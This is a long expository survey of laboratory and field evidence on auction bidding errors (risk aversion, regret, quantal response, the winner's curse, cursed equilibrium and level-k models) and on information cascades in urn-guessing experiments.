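In second-price auctions with five bidders, participants bid more than their value 67 per cent of the time, and within five cents of it only 27 per cent of the time. Neither beliefs nor attitudes to risk can justify bidding above value, so it is a mistake. In an earlier experiment, people settled on bidding their true values, but the rules did not allow them to bid more. Kagel and Levin suggest that bidding above value seems to improve the chance of winning at no cost, and that bidders seldom learn otherwise because winners lost money only about a quarter of the time. In ascending auctions, where the price rises until one bidder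 is left, the incentives are the same, but bidders learn within a few rounds to drop out at their value. Someone who stays in beyond that point can see that she will lose money if she wins.

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, revised in September 2026, used these results as a benchmark for language models. They estimate that the average human bid missed the equilibrium by 25 per cent of the typical equilibrium bid in first-price auctions and by 6 per cent in second-price auctions. They reconstructed the bids from published summary statistics, and the first figure is probably too high, because with five bidders even a bid equal to one's full value is only 25 per cent above the equilibrium, and 92 per cent of the bids were below value. The finding that people missed by more in first-price auctions is more believable than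 the size of the difference.

*The overbidding-myth and the underbidding-bias in first-price auctions* reports that people overbid when their values are high but underbid when they are low, and attributes at least part of the overbidding usually found in experiments to designs that rule out underbidding. If values start at zero, for example, a bidder with a value of 2 and one rival should bid 1, so she has little room to bid too low.

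### Risk aversion and regret

The oldest explanation is risk aversion. A cautious bidder accepts a smaller profit in exchange for a better chance of winning. If she values an amount of money m at m^k, with k below 1, the equilibrium bid becomes

v(n − 1)/(n − 1 + k)

With k = 1, this is the risk-neutral bid. With k = 1/2, the square-root case from the concert game, a bidder who has one rival and a value of 60 bids 40 instead of 30.

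Other explanations produce the same formula. Suppose that the bidder is risk-neutral but treats a winning chance of p as if it were p². She then maximises p²(v − b), which gives the same bid as maximising p√(v − b), as the square-root bidder does. Or suppose that she feels regret. If she wins, she may regret bidding more than she needed to, and if she loses to a bid below her value, she may regret the missed profit. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok give these regrets weights α and β relative to actual profit, and find that k = (1 + α)/(1 + β). A bidder who minds missed profits as much as she enjoys real ones, and doesn't mind overpaying, has k = 1/2 and also bids 40. Experimenters therefore can't use bids in an ordinary first-price auction to tell which explanation is right, and have had to change something else.

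Kirchkamp, Reiss and Sadrieh (2006), in *A pure variation of risk in private-value auctions*, varied the amount of risk. With less risk, people overbid less in first-price auctions, and their bids in second-price auctions did not change, as risk aversion predicts. Kagel and Levin's results from third-price auctions are harder to explain by risk aversion. In these auctions, which exist only in laboratories, the winner pays the third-highest bid. With n bidders, the risk-neutral equilibrium is for a bidder with value v to bid v(n − 1)/(n − 2). This is more than her value and exposes her to losses, so a risk-averse bidder should bid less. With five bidders, 61 per cent of bids were below the risk-neutral level, as predicted, but with ten, 60 per cent were above it. Kagel and Levin think that bidders may be risk-averse and also make the kind of error seen in second-price auctions.

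If risk aversion were the whole explanation, people should be risk-averse in other tasks too. Mark Isaac and Duncan James estimated each person's attitude to risk from both a first-price auction and a task in which they priced a gamble. According to Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok, those who looked risk-averse in the auction looked risk-loving in the other task.

To test whether regret affects bids, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok varied what participants learned after each auction. Each person bid against two computer programs and knew the range of the programs' values. Participants could not collude with the programs and had little reason to spite them. The programs bid two thirds of their value, which is the equilibrium strategy. Participants were told that this strategy would maximise a bidder's expected profit if all the other bidders used it too, but not what it was. Those who learned only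 the winning bid, and so how much profit they had missed, bid 77 per cent of their value on average. Those who also learned how much they had overpaid when they won bid 73 per cent.

Long and Tong (2023), in *Replication Report for “Regret and Feedback Information in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions”*, repeated the comparison four times at two universities, online and in person. The difference was in the same direction each time, but it was 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points instead of the original 4, and only one of the four results was statistically significant. Average bids were at least 71 per cent of value in every condition. Feedback about overpaying probably lowers bids a little, but most of the overbidding remains.

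Filiz and Ozbay (2006), in *Auctions with Anticipated Regret*, tested whether people take future regret into account when they bid. Before bidding, one group knew that they would learn the winning bid if they lost, a second that they would learn the second-highest bid if they won, and a third that they would learn nothing. The first group bid significantly above the equilibrium, while the second showed no sign of anticipating regret. Because there was only one auction, the difference can't come from learning over repeated rounds.

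### Small losses and noisy choices

Glenn Harrison objected in 1989 that the experiments gave people little incentive to find the equilibrium. In one of Kagel and Levin's five-person auctions, for example, if a bidder has a middling value of 14.15 dollars and the others bid as predicted, her best bid is 11.32, with an expected profit of about 18 cents. If she bids 12.74 instead, she expects about 14 cents, so overbidding by 1.42 dollars costs her less than 4 cents.

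The small cost of bidding errors explains why bids are scattered, but not why most of them are too high. With two bidders, bidding 10 dollars too high costs as much as bidding 10 dollars too low, and with five bidders, bidding 10 dollars too low costs less.

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, makes the cost of errors part of the prediction. Each player chooses better actions more often, but not always. In its most common form, described by Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *S Equilibrium*, the probability of an action a is

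P(a) = exp(λπ(a)) / Σ exp(λπ(a′))

where π(a) is its expected payoff and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number λ measures how strongly payoffs affect choices. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows without limit the player almost always chooses the best one. It is an equilibrium because π(a) must be calculated against opponents who make errors at the rates the formula gives.

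In *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) applied a version of this model to two-person auctions with bids in whole dollars. They used two sets of values with the same equilibrium bids but different expected losses from bidding too high or too low. In one set, the values were 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11 dollars, with equilibrium bids of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Against a rival who follows the equilibrium, a bidder with a value of 8 expects to earn 3.00 dollars from a bid of 4, 2.92 from a bid of 3 and 2.75 from a bid of 5. With λ = 4, she would choose 4 about 1.4 times as often as 3, and 2.7 times as often as 5. If errors depend only on how much money they lose, most errors with this set of values should therefore be bids below the equilibrium.

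Participants overbid with both sets of values, and more often when overbidding reduced their expected earnings less. So the size of the loss affects how people err, but something else pushes bids up. Goeree and colleagues found that the model closely fit the whole distribution of bids once they added risk aversion. Adding a distorted view of probabilities worked equally well, as the formulas above suggest, and adding pleasure in winning worked significantly worse.

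A close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Goeree and García-Pola point out that researchers usually choose the form of the error formula after seeing the data, and so pick the best of a large set of predictions. In their experiments on games other than auctions, they rejected the model's predictions in most of the games.

### Wrong beliefs or wrong replies

Armantier and Treich (2006), in *Overbidding in Independant Private-Values Auctions and Misperception of Probabilities*, tested whether wrong beliefs cause overbidding. They used the auction with values from 0 to 11 and paid 80 people partly for predicting their own chance of winning with various bids. Participants were far too pessimistic. They gave a bid of 3 a 20 per cent chance of winning when the true chance was 47 per cent, and a bid of 5 a 45 per cent chance when it was 74. Raising the bid from 3 to 5 therefore seemed to more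 than double the chance of winning, when it actually increased it by about half. This distortion is roughly the kind that mimics risk aversion, since squaring the true chances would give 22 and 55 per cent.

Given these beliefs, their bids were only slightly too high. Half of the participants also saw the true chances after each round. This group's predictions improved first, and then its bids fell. By the last three of 15 rounds, the group bid 5.29 on average with a value of 11, against 6.57 for the other participants and an equilibrium bid of 5. Its members chose the equilibrium bid for every value 42 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the others. This is the strongest evidence that wrong beliefs cause overbidding, but a table of true chances also makes the best bid easier to calculate, so it may also have helped people choose better bids given their beliefs.

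Kirchkamp and Reiß also observed expectations and bids separately, but came to the opposite conclusion. In their data, wrong expectations explained underbidding, if anything, and bids departed from equilibrium because bidders did not respond well to their own expectations. The two results are compatible if people predict their rivals' bids fairly accurately but are bad at working out their chance of winning from those predictions.

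Other experiments remove the need to predict what rival bidders will do. Crawford and Iriberri cite an experiment by Robert Dorsey and Laura Razzolini in which people chose between lotteries with the same incentives as an auction in equilibrium. They still chose the equivalent of overbidding, but less than in the auction. Crawford and Iriberri also cite Tibor Neugebauer and Selten, who found more underbidding than overbidding when people first faced computer bidders that bid at random. This suggests that people partly learn to overbid, and what they learn depends on whether they see the winning bids.

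In *Separating probability weighting and risk aversion in first-price auctions*, Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker (2022) had 208 people bid online against a computer that they knew would draw its bid at random between 100 and a ceiling. The ceiling was 300 in one auction and 400 or 500 in the other. The participants' values ranged from 226 to 500. A risk-neutral bidder should bid halfway between 100 and her value whatever the ceiling is, so she never has a reason to exceed 300. A risk-averse bidder with a high value should bid exactly 300 when that is the ceiling, because she is then sure to win, and more than 300 when the ceiling is higher. Someone who overrates small chances and underrates large ones should, for some values, bid more against the lower ceiling.

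Each explanation fitted some participants, and at a value of 500, 30 per cent showed the risk-averse pattern. But even allowing each person two departures from theory, 102 of the 208 fitted neither explanation. The most common departure was to bid less against the lower ceiling while staying below it, which is inconsistent with both theories. Haruvy and colleagues suggest that the low ceiling may have acted as an anchor and pulled bids down.

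## Auctions for an object of unknown value

In a common-value auction, the object is worth roughly the same to every bidder, but none of them knows how much. When an oil company wins a drilling lease, for example, it learns that all the other companies offered less after doing their own surveys, which suggests that the lease is worth less than its own survey indicated. To bid well, a company has to take this into account before it bids. In a private-value auction, by contrast, winning tells a bidder nothing about the object's value to her. Common-value auctions therefore test whether people update their beliefs correctly as well as whether they predict their rivals' bids. People do badly in them, and economists still disagree about whether the mistake lies in updating or in predicting rivals.

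### Buying a company from someone who knows its worth

William Samuelson and Max Bazerman (1985) devised a problem with the same difficulty but only one bidder. A buyer makes a single offer b for a company. The company's value to its owner, v, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the owner knows v. The company would be worth 1.5v to the buyer, and the owner accepts any offer of at least v.

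It is tempting to reason that the company is worth 50 to the owner on average, and so 75 to the buyer, which means that an offer of 60 should benefit both. But the owner accepts 60 only if v is 60 or less. The average v among those companies is 30, so they are worth 45 on average to the buyer, who has paid 60. In general, acceptance means that v lies between 0 and b, with an average of b/2, so the expected worth to the buyer is 1.5 × b/2 = 0.75b. The owner accepts with probability b/100, and the buyer's expected profit is

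(b/100) × (0.75b − b) = −b²/400

The best offer is therefore 0, even though every company is worth more to the buyer than to its owner.

Most of Samuelson and Bazerman's participants offered between 50 and 75. Sheryl Ball, Bazerman and John Carroll (1991) had people play 20 rounds and see their result after each one, and the average offer fell only from 57 to 55. The results are hard to learn from because, in 100 rounds, someone who always offers 60 can expect to buy nothing in 40, lose money in 40 and make a profit in 20.

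Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, removed the owner from the problem. Each participant chose an offer and then picked one of 100 face-down cards on a screen, with values from 0 to 99. If her offer was at least the card's value, she paid the offer and received one and a half times that value. People still offered too much, even though they had no other person's behaviour to predict.

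Some versions had only two card values, such as 20 and 119. An offer of 20 buys the cheap cards at a profit of 10 each. An offer of 119 buys every card and loses 14.75 on average. An offer in between buys only the cheap cards, for more than 20 each. Participants rarely made offers in between, but they often offered 119. When Charness and Levin presented the problem as a choice between simple lotteries, about 80 per cent of participants chose correctly. Most people can therefore pick the better gamble once someone else has worked out what each offer leads to, and a taste for gambling can explain only a minority of the bad offers.

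### The winner's curse

Bazerman and Samuelson had found the same mistake in an auction two years earlier. According to Thaler (1988), their participants were MBA students at Boston University, who bid for jars of coins and of other objects such as paper clips. Each jar was worth 8.00 dollars. The students' average estimate was 5.13 dollars, but the average winning bid was 10.01 dollars. Although the typical student underestimated the jar's value, the winner was usually someone who had overestimated it.

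The winner's curse occurs when bidders fail to allow for what winning implies about the object's value, and the winner pays more than the object is worth. Three petroleum engineers, E. C. Capen, R. V. Clapp and W. M. Campbell, described it in 1971 to explain the oil industry's poor returns on offshore leases. They wrote that a company that bids what it thinks a tract is worth "will, in the long run, be taken for a cleaning." Some economists use the term more loosely for any bidding above equilibrium in a common-value auction.

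Kagel and Levin's 1986 experiment gave bidders precise information in place of a jar to look at. The experimenters drew a value s at random from a wide range. Each of n bidders received a private signal, equally likely to be anywhere within ε dollars of s, and the highest bidder won and paid her bid. For most signals, a bidder's best estimate of s from her own signal x is simply x. But the highest of n signals is too high by an average of

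ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With ε = 18, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 10.80 dollars with four bidders and 13.50 with seven. The more rivals a winner has beaten, the more she should lower her estimate. But more rivals are also a reason to bid more aggressively, and in this design the two effects cancel out almost exactly. The equilibrium bid is therefore about x − ε for any number of bidders, and the winner earns 2ε/(n + 1) on average.

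Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, reanalysed the data. For ε = 18, the winners' average profits compare with the equilibrium as follows:

| Bidders | Equilibrium profit (dollars) | Actual profit (dollars) | Bids observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.00 | 4.62 | 27 |
| 4 | 7.20 | 4.15 | 120 |
| 5 | 6.00 | −0.31 | 15 |
| 6 | 5.14 | 1.41 | 60 |
| 7 | 4.50 | −1.37 | 77 |

The row for five bidders comes from only three auctions, but the pattern is fairly clear. Winners in small groups made a little over half of what they could have made, and winners in groups of seven lost money.

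### Experienced bidders and oil leases

Kagel and Levin found that people who had already taken part in many such auctions avoided the curse. But what people learn does not seem to transfer easily. Dyer, Kagel and Levin reported in 1989 that construction managers who bid for contracts at work did no better in the laboratory than students. Charness and Levin summarise a similar result from Glenn Harrison and John List, later published as *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments* (2007). Experienced traders largely avoided the curse in roles they knew, but often suffered from it in unfamiliar ones. They may have learned rules that work in their own market without learning the inference behind them.

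Oil companies bid very large sums and have many chances to learn. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau (1987) compared winning bids for American offshore leases with what the tracts later produced. Companies made money on average, but lost money in auctions with seven or more bidders. Thirteen of the 18 firms would have earned more if they had cut all their bids by some fixed proportion. Hendricks and Porter (1988) studied tracts next to ones that a company already owned. Companies without a neighbouring tract lost an average of 2.69 million dollars when no owner of a neighbouring tract bid against them, and gained 0.78 million when one did. Overall they lost an average of 0.42 million, but results varied so much that this loss is not distinguishable from zero.

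Hendricks, Joris Pinkse and Porter (2003), however, found that bidders for leases sold from 1954 to 1970 were aware of the winner's curse and that their bids were largely consistent with equilibrium. Eyster and Rabin think that economists read the older studies too generously. In their view, researchers had no model of a partial curse, so they could not measure it and tended to conclude that it was absent.

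### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin built such a model. They assume that players know how often others take each action but underestimate how far those actions depend on private information. Let σ₂(a₂ | t₂) be the probability that type t₂ of player 2 takes action a₂. Averaged over the types that player 1 considers possible, the probability of that action is

σ̄₂(a₂ | t₁) = Σ p(t₂ | t₁) σ₂(a₂ | t₂)

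where the sum runs over all types t₂. Player 1 acts as if type t₂ takes action a₂ with probability

c σ̄₂(a₂ | t₁) + (1 − c) σ₂(a₂ | t₂)

The number c, between 0 and 1, measures a player's cursedness. In a cursed equilibrium, every type of every player chooses a best reply to beliefs of this kind. When c = 0, this is an ordinary Bayesian equilibrium, and when c = 1, players see no connection between other players' actions and those players' private information.

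In the company problem, a cursed buyer knows that an offer of b succeeds with probability b/100. She gives weight 1 − c to the correct worth of the companies she would get, 0.75b, and weight c to the average worth of all companies, 75. The profit she expects is

(b/100) × [75c + 0.75b(1 − c) − b]

which is highest at

b = 75c/(0.5 + 1.5c)

This gives an offer of 0 for c = 0, 30 for c = 0.5 and 37.5 for c = 1. Even c = 0.2 gives an offer of nearly 19, so a small degree of cursedness causes a substantial loss. But no value of c gives an offer between 50 and 75, where most people's offers lie.

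The model does better at predicting the direction of errors. Charles Holt and Roger Sherman (1994) changed the range of v and kept everything else the same, with a computer following a known rule as the seller:

| Range of v | Best offer | Fully cursed offer | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

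In the last row, a buyer profits most by offering enough to buy every company. A higher offer attracts better companies, but a cursed buyer overlooks this and offers too little. A buyer who merely enjoyed winning would have no reason to offer less than 1.00, so the underbidding is good evidence that people neglect what acceptance implies about a company's value.

For Kagel and Levin's auctions, the model gives a bid of about

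x − ε + cε(n − 2)/n

If c = 0.5 and ε = 18, the winner earns $2.70 on average with four bidders and loses $1.93 with seven. The change from profit to loss therefore does not require people to think differently when they have more rivals. With four or more bidders, Eyster and Rabin's estimates of c are mostly between 0.4 and 0.9 and do not rise with the number of bidders. With three bidders, the estimates are well above 1, which the model does not allow. Some of the excess is probably due to the overbidding that also occurs with private values.

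A design by Christopher Avery and Kagel (1997) rules out several other explanations. Two bidders each receive a signal between 1 and 4, the object is worth the sum of the signals, and the winner pays the losing bid. In the symmetric equilibrium each bids twice her signal, so a bidder with signal x who beats a lower signal y pays 2y for an object worth x + y. A fully cursed bidder adds the average signal to her own and bids x + 2.5. If both do this, the winner's profit is x − 2.5, so a winner with a signal below 2.5 loses money.

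Inexperienced participants bid about x + 2.95 on average, slightly above the cursed line. People who had already played 25 auctions bid about 2.02 + 1.31x, which is nearer to equilibrium, and their estimated c was 0.63. Overconfidence about signals cannot explain these bids, because each bidder knew her own part of the value exactly. Neither risk aversion nor mistaken beliefs about how the signals are distributed would change the equilibrium. Eyster and Rabin acknowledge that people may instead be avoiding extreme bids.

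Eyster and Rabin report that any c between 0 and 0.6 fits better than Bayesian equilibrium in every experiment they analysed, except for one condition in one of them. Adding a parameter can always improve the best fit, so it is more impressive that almost any moderate value helps. They have not shown that each person has one c that carries over from game to game, which they regard as the eventual test. The model also implies, oddly, that a cursed buyer would make a positive offer even for a company that was always worth less to the buyer than to the owner, which they find somewhat unlikely.

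An average c can also be a poor description of individuals. Turocy and Cason (2015), in *Bidding in first-price and second-price interdependent-values auctions*, had 192 students bid in pairs for an object whose value to each bidder depended partly on the other's signal. They varied the strength of this dependence so that the equilibrium bids stayed the same while the cursed bids changed. More than half of the students were either fully cursed or not cursed at all, so an estimate of 0.5 for a group may describe hardly anyone in it.

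### Level-k bidders

The level-k model explains the same mistake without assuming any failure of inference. It starts from an imaginary level-0 player who follows some simple rule. A level-1 player chooses a best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses a best reply to level 1, and so on. In estimates from other games, most people are at levels 1 and 2.

In Crawford and Iriberri's model, a level-0 bidder bids at random. A level-1 bidder believes that the others bid this way, and given that belief she is right to infer nothing about the object's value from winning. In a second-price auction she bids as a fully cursed bidder does. A level-2 bidder believes that the others are level-1 bidders, whose bids rise with their signals, so she allows for what winning implies. If level-1 bidders overbid, she bids below the equilibrium, because beating their high bids is worse news about the value than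 beating equilibrium bids. The model therefore predicts that some people avoid the curse and others do not. Crawford and Iriberri present it as a model of how people play before they have learned what others do.

In the company problem, a level-1 buyer's offer depends on the level-0 rule. If a level-0 owner picks a random threshold from 0 to 100, regardless of v, and accepts any offer above it, a level-1 buyer offers 37.5, the same as a fully cursed buyer. If a level-0 owner instead tosses a coin to decide whether to accept, whatever the offer, a level-1 buyer offers 0. A level-2 buyer offers 0 under either rule, because she expects a level-1 owner, who accepts exactly when the offer is at least v.

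### Whether wrong beliefs are the cause

The cursed and level-k models both assume that people choose best replies to mistaken beliefs about others. Charness and Levin's card experiment counts against this, since people made the same mistake when there were no other players to hold beliefs about. But it was not an auction, and it had no comparison group facing human opponents. Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010), in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, designed an auction that deals with both problems.

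Two bidders each receive a signal from 0 to 10. The object is worth the higher of the two signals, and the winner pays the losing bid. Nobody should bid below her signal, because the object is worth at least that much. If both bidders follow this rule, bidding above the signal is also a mistake, because the higher bid changes the outcome only when the rival has bid at least as much as the object is worth. So each bidder should bid exactly her signal. A bidder who thinks that winning conveys no information instead bids the object's expected value given her own signal, which is 5.91 for a signal of 4.

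Participants played 11 auctions against one another, bidding once for each possible signal and getting no feedback. They then played 11 more against a computer that they knew would repeat their own earlier bids. If a participant had bid 6 with a signal of 4, for example, the computer also bid 6 with a signal of 4. For a participant who had always overbid, bidding her signal was a best response to her own earlier bids.

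In the main group, 25 of 62 people overbid in most of the first 11 auctions. When these 25 then bid against their own earlier bids, 14 kept overbidding, with no sign of lower bids, and only six switched to bidding their signal or less. In another group, where people could see their earlier bids on the screen, 10 of the 18 overbidders also continued. People in a third group could not bid below their signals and knew that their opponents couldn't either, which removes the main justification for overbidding. When they overbid, they did so by almost the same average amount as people in the other groups.

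Miguel Costa-Gomes and Makoto Shimoji objected in 2015 that bidding against a computer program with a known rule is a single-person decision, so game-theoretic concepts do not properly apply to it. This protects the two models from direct refutation, but if people make the same error where the models don't apply, the models probably don't identify its cause where they do. Colin Camerer, Salvatore Nunnari and Thomas Palfrey replied that overbidding in this kind of auction fits a combination of wrong beliefs and quantal response, in which small losses do little to deter errors. The incentives were indeed weak. In the main group, the people who kept overbidding gave up an average of 2.81 dollars over the 11 auctions against the computer, or about 25 cents per auction. Such noise can explain why few people bid optimally, but one would still expect bids to fall somewhat, and they did not.

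Ivanov and colleagues left three ways to defend models such as cursed equilibrium. People may follow a fixed rule of thumb, such as bidding what their own signal suggests, and so bid as if they held cursed beliefs. They may miss the link between signals and bids just as badly when the bids are their own, even if those bids are shown on the screen. Or cursed equilibrium may describe a failure to update on winning, although its formal definition concerns mistaken beliefs. In the first and third cases, the model may describe people's bids correctly but their reasoning wrongly.

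A 2025 working paper by Nagel, Niederle and Emanuel Vespa, cited in Cohen and Li's *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), also had people bid against computer players that copied their own past behaviour. It too found evidence against the idea that people literally hold cursed beliefs, and it attributed much of the winner's curse to failures in reasoning about contingencies. Niederle also co-wrote the earlier study, so the two are not fully independent. Moser likewise found that errors in hypothetical thinking explain a substantial part of the curse. Koch and Penczynski think a complete account needs both mistaken beliefs and faulty conditioning.

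*The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) reports a result that fits none of these accounts easily. It compares ordinary common-value auctions with strategically equivalent ones in which the unknown quantity is a probability instead of a value. People overbid substantially in the first kind but bid in line with equilibrium in the second. If they simply ignored what winning implies, they should overbid in both. The paper traces the difference to how people estimate the object's value, not to how they bid given that estimate.

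### Events people see and events they must imagine

Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, review experiments in which people fail to maximise their earnings because they do not think through each contingency separately. A bidder in a sealed auction has to reason about the hypothetical case in which everyone else has bid less, and she might do better if she could see that they had.

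Esponda and Vespa (2014) tested this with voting. A vote matters only if the others are evenly split, and such a split can be evidence about which choice is right. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) reports that only 22 per cent of participants voted strategically when everyone voted at once without feedback. Forty rounds of detailed feedback raised this to 50 per cent. When people voted in sequence, so that they didn't have to imagine the split, 76 per cent voted strategically without feedback. But the skill did not carry over when participants went back to voting at the same time after 90 rounds in sequence, and the share voting strategically fell by about 54 percentage points.

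Cursed equilibrium cannot explain this, because it gives the same prediction whether or not a player sees the other's action before choosing. Cohen and Li illustrate the problem with a bet between two people. Each accepts or declines, and money changes hands only if both accept:

| State (each has probability 1/3) | Player 1's gain | Player 2's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 |

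Player 1 knows only whether the state is 3, so she accepts unless it is. Player 2 knows only whether it is 1. If it isn't, he thinks states 2 and 3 are equally likely. He should decline, because player 1 will accept in state 2, where he loses, but not in state 3. A fully cursed player 2 thinks she accepts half the time whatever the state, so he expects to gain ½ × (½ × 3 − ½ × 1) = 0.50 and accepts.

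Now suppose that player 1 moves first and player 2 sees her accept. He can then realise much more easily that the state must be 2, but cursed equilibrium still predicts that he accepts. In Cohen and Li's sequential cursed equilibrium, players update on what they have observed but neglect the information in events they only imagine. Player 2 therefore accepts when they choose at the same time and declines when he has seen her accept. Cohen and Li find the model consistent with treatment effects that contradict both Bayesian and cursed equilibrium in three experiments on hypothetical thinking.

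The same idea suggests that people should do better in ascending auctions, where they watch rivals drop out. Several experiments have found less cursed bidding there than in sealed auctions. But in *An experimental study of a continuous Japanese-English auction for the wallet game*, Georgalos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) found that the winner's curse still occurred in a substantial fraction of ascending auctions. Bidders appeared to rely on the object's expected value, as in Avery and Kagel's sealed version.

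Cohen and Li (2026) address a different weakness of cursed equilibrium, which assumes that players know how often others take each action. That is plausible only after long experience, but experience also makes the curse fade. Cursed rationalizability drops the assumption. It starts with all possible actions and repeatedly deletes those that are not a cursed reply to any belief about the actions that remain. If players are also required to rule nothing out at first, it gives essentially the same predictions as full cursedness for Holt and Sherman's company problem, and a bid of x + 2.5 in Avery and Kagel's auction. These experiments therefore support the inference error, but they don't show that people have learned how others play, and they don't distinguish between the two cursed models.

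The new model differs from level-k reasoning because a cursed player repeats the inference error at every step. A level-k player who reasons through enough steps ends up with play that fully rational players could also choose, whatever the level-0 rule.

Cohen and Li also apply it to a betting game that Ylva Søvik reported in 2009. There are four equally likely states, a bet takes place only if both players accept it, and declining pays 1. The bet only moves money between the players:

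| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's gain | 32 | −28 | 20 | −16 |
| Player 2's gain | −32 | 28 | −20 | 16 |

Player 1 can tell only whether the state is in {A, B} or {C, D}. Player 2 can identify A and D but cannot tell B from C. Everyone except player 2 in state A expects to gain on average. But player 2 declines in A, so player 1 should decline at {A, B}. Player 2 should therefore decline at {B, C}, and player 1 should then decline at {C, D}. Many participants bet in each of these three cases. Søvik also ran a version in which someone who accepted a bet that the other player declined received nothing instead of 1. Betting in those cases fell by 20 to 27 percentage points. Cohen and Li show that in this version only highly cursed players should still bet, so a population whose members vary in cursedness would produce such a fall.

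None of these models covers Charness and Levin's card experiment or people bidding against their own earlier bids. Cohen and Li acknowledge this. They see cursed play as the form a broader error takes in games, and they doubt that a simple model built from game-theoretic concepts could capture the rest of that error.

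## Guessing after seeing what others guessed

An auction bidder has to learn from her rivals' behaviour while competing with them. Economists isolate the learning with a simpler game in which players take turns guessing a hidden fact. Each player sees the earlier guesses and earns money only if her own guess is right, so nobody gains by misleading anyone. A player has to work out what private information lies behind the earlier guesses and combine it with her own.

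### Two guesses can be enough

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the best-known version in 1997, using students at the University of Virginia as subjects. One of two urns is chosen at random, with equal probability. Urn A holds two balls of colour a for every ball of colour b, and urn B holds the reverse. Six players take turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they think it came from. In Harsanyi's terms, a player's type is the colour of the ball she drew, which matches the correct urn two times in three.

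Each a ball that a player knows about doubles the odds on urn A, and each b ball halves them. The odds start at 1 to 1. Suppose the first two players both guess A:

1. The first player must have drawn a, which makes the odds 2 to 1. Everyone can tell this from her guess.
2. If the second player also drew a, the odds are 4 to 1 and she guesses A. If she drew b, the odds are back to even. Assume that she then goes with her own ball, so that a guess of A reveals an a.
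3. The third player starts from odds of 4 to 1. If she draws b, the odds are still 2 to 1 on A, so she should guess A whatever she draws.
4. The fourth player knows this, so she learns nothing from the third guess. She is in the same position as the third player and should also guess A, and so should everyone after her.

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, and separately Abhijit Banerjee, described this pattern, now called an information cascade, in 1992. Every player acts sensibly, but the group stops learning once one urn is two guesses ahead. The first two players both draw the misleading colour one time in nine and the correct colour four times in nine. Otherwise their guesses cancel and the third player starts afresh. So one cascade in five settles on the wrong urn, however long the line of players. Someone who saw 40 draws herself would name the right urn well over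 95 per cent of the time.

The theory is hard to test without seeing the balls, because any sequence of guesses is possible in equilibrium. If the first player guesses A, a second player who drew b has no reason to prefer either guess and may copy the first. If she would copy, her guess reveals nothing about her draw, and the third player faces the same choice. The sequence A, A, A, B is then possible. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what everyone drew.

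### Students who followed their own ball

Cascades formed in Anderson and Holt's experiment. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reanalysed 45 of the sequences. In 64 per cent, one urn got two guesses ahead and every later player guessed the same urn. In another 27 per cent, a cascade started but someone broke it. These counts overstate the support for the theory because they include runs in which everybody happened to draw the same colour. Players whose own ball contradicted the cascade are a better test, and they broke it more than a quarter of the time. Players whose ball agreed with the cascade broke it in nearly 5 per cent of cases, which Bayes' rule cannot justify.

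Anderson and Holt thought that their students had generally used the information efficiently. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that the students had used Bayes' rule at all. They put the problem in the final exam of a microeconomics course that had covered Bayesian decisions, and 63 students answered it for about 5 per cent of their grade. Each student read what hypothetical earlier players had guessed and was told that all of them had decided rationally, which removed any doubt about what to believe about those players.

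| Earlier guesses | Accuracy of their signals | Own signal and its accuracy | Correct guess | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | a, 90% | B | 6 of 21 |
| A, A | 60% | b, 65% | A | 7 of 21 |
| B, B, B, B | 60% | a, 65% | A | 16 of 21 |

The prior chance of A was 49 per cent. In the last row, the second guess of B was already part of a cascade, so only the first carries information, and the student's own better signal outweighs it. Students did well there, but "follow your own signal" also gives the right answer. That rule matches 45 of the 63 answers (71 per cent), while Bayes' rule matches 29 (46 per cent). Huck and Oechssler print 53 per cent for Bayes' rule, which does not match their own counts. Nobody explained the reasoning correctly in the first two tasks, and three students did so in the third.

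The guess scored as correct had only a 51 per cent chance of being right in the first task and about 54 per cent in the other two, so a student could weigh the evidence nearly correctly and still lose all the points. The evidence is clearer in Anderson and Holt's basic game, where the odds favour the third player's better guess by 2 to 1.

Huck and Oechssler also reanalysed Anderson and Holt's sessions with less symmetric urns, focusing on the 79 decisions where Bayes' rule gave a different answer from simply counting the signals for each side. Students followed Bayes' rule in 39 of these and their own signal in 52. These counts overlap because Bayes' rule matched the student's own signal in 21 decisions. Students improved little with practice, making 84 correct decisions out of 108 in the first two rounds and 89 out of 108 in the last two.

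### A dispute over thirteen experiments

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 urn experiments to test whether people follow others when doing so pays. For every combination of earlier guesses and own signal, he calculated how often the signal was wrong and compared this with how often players went against it. The method needs no theory of what players think about each other. Players with rational expectations, meaning beliefs that match how others actually behave, should contradict their own signal once the odds against it pass 1 to 1. The average player did so only when the odds passed 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most players did not do it, and according to Weizsäcker's 2008 working paper, players in these situations earned 53 per cent of what they could have.

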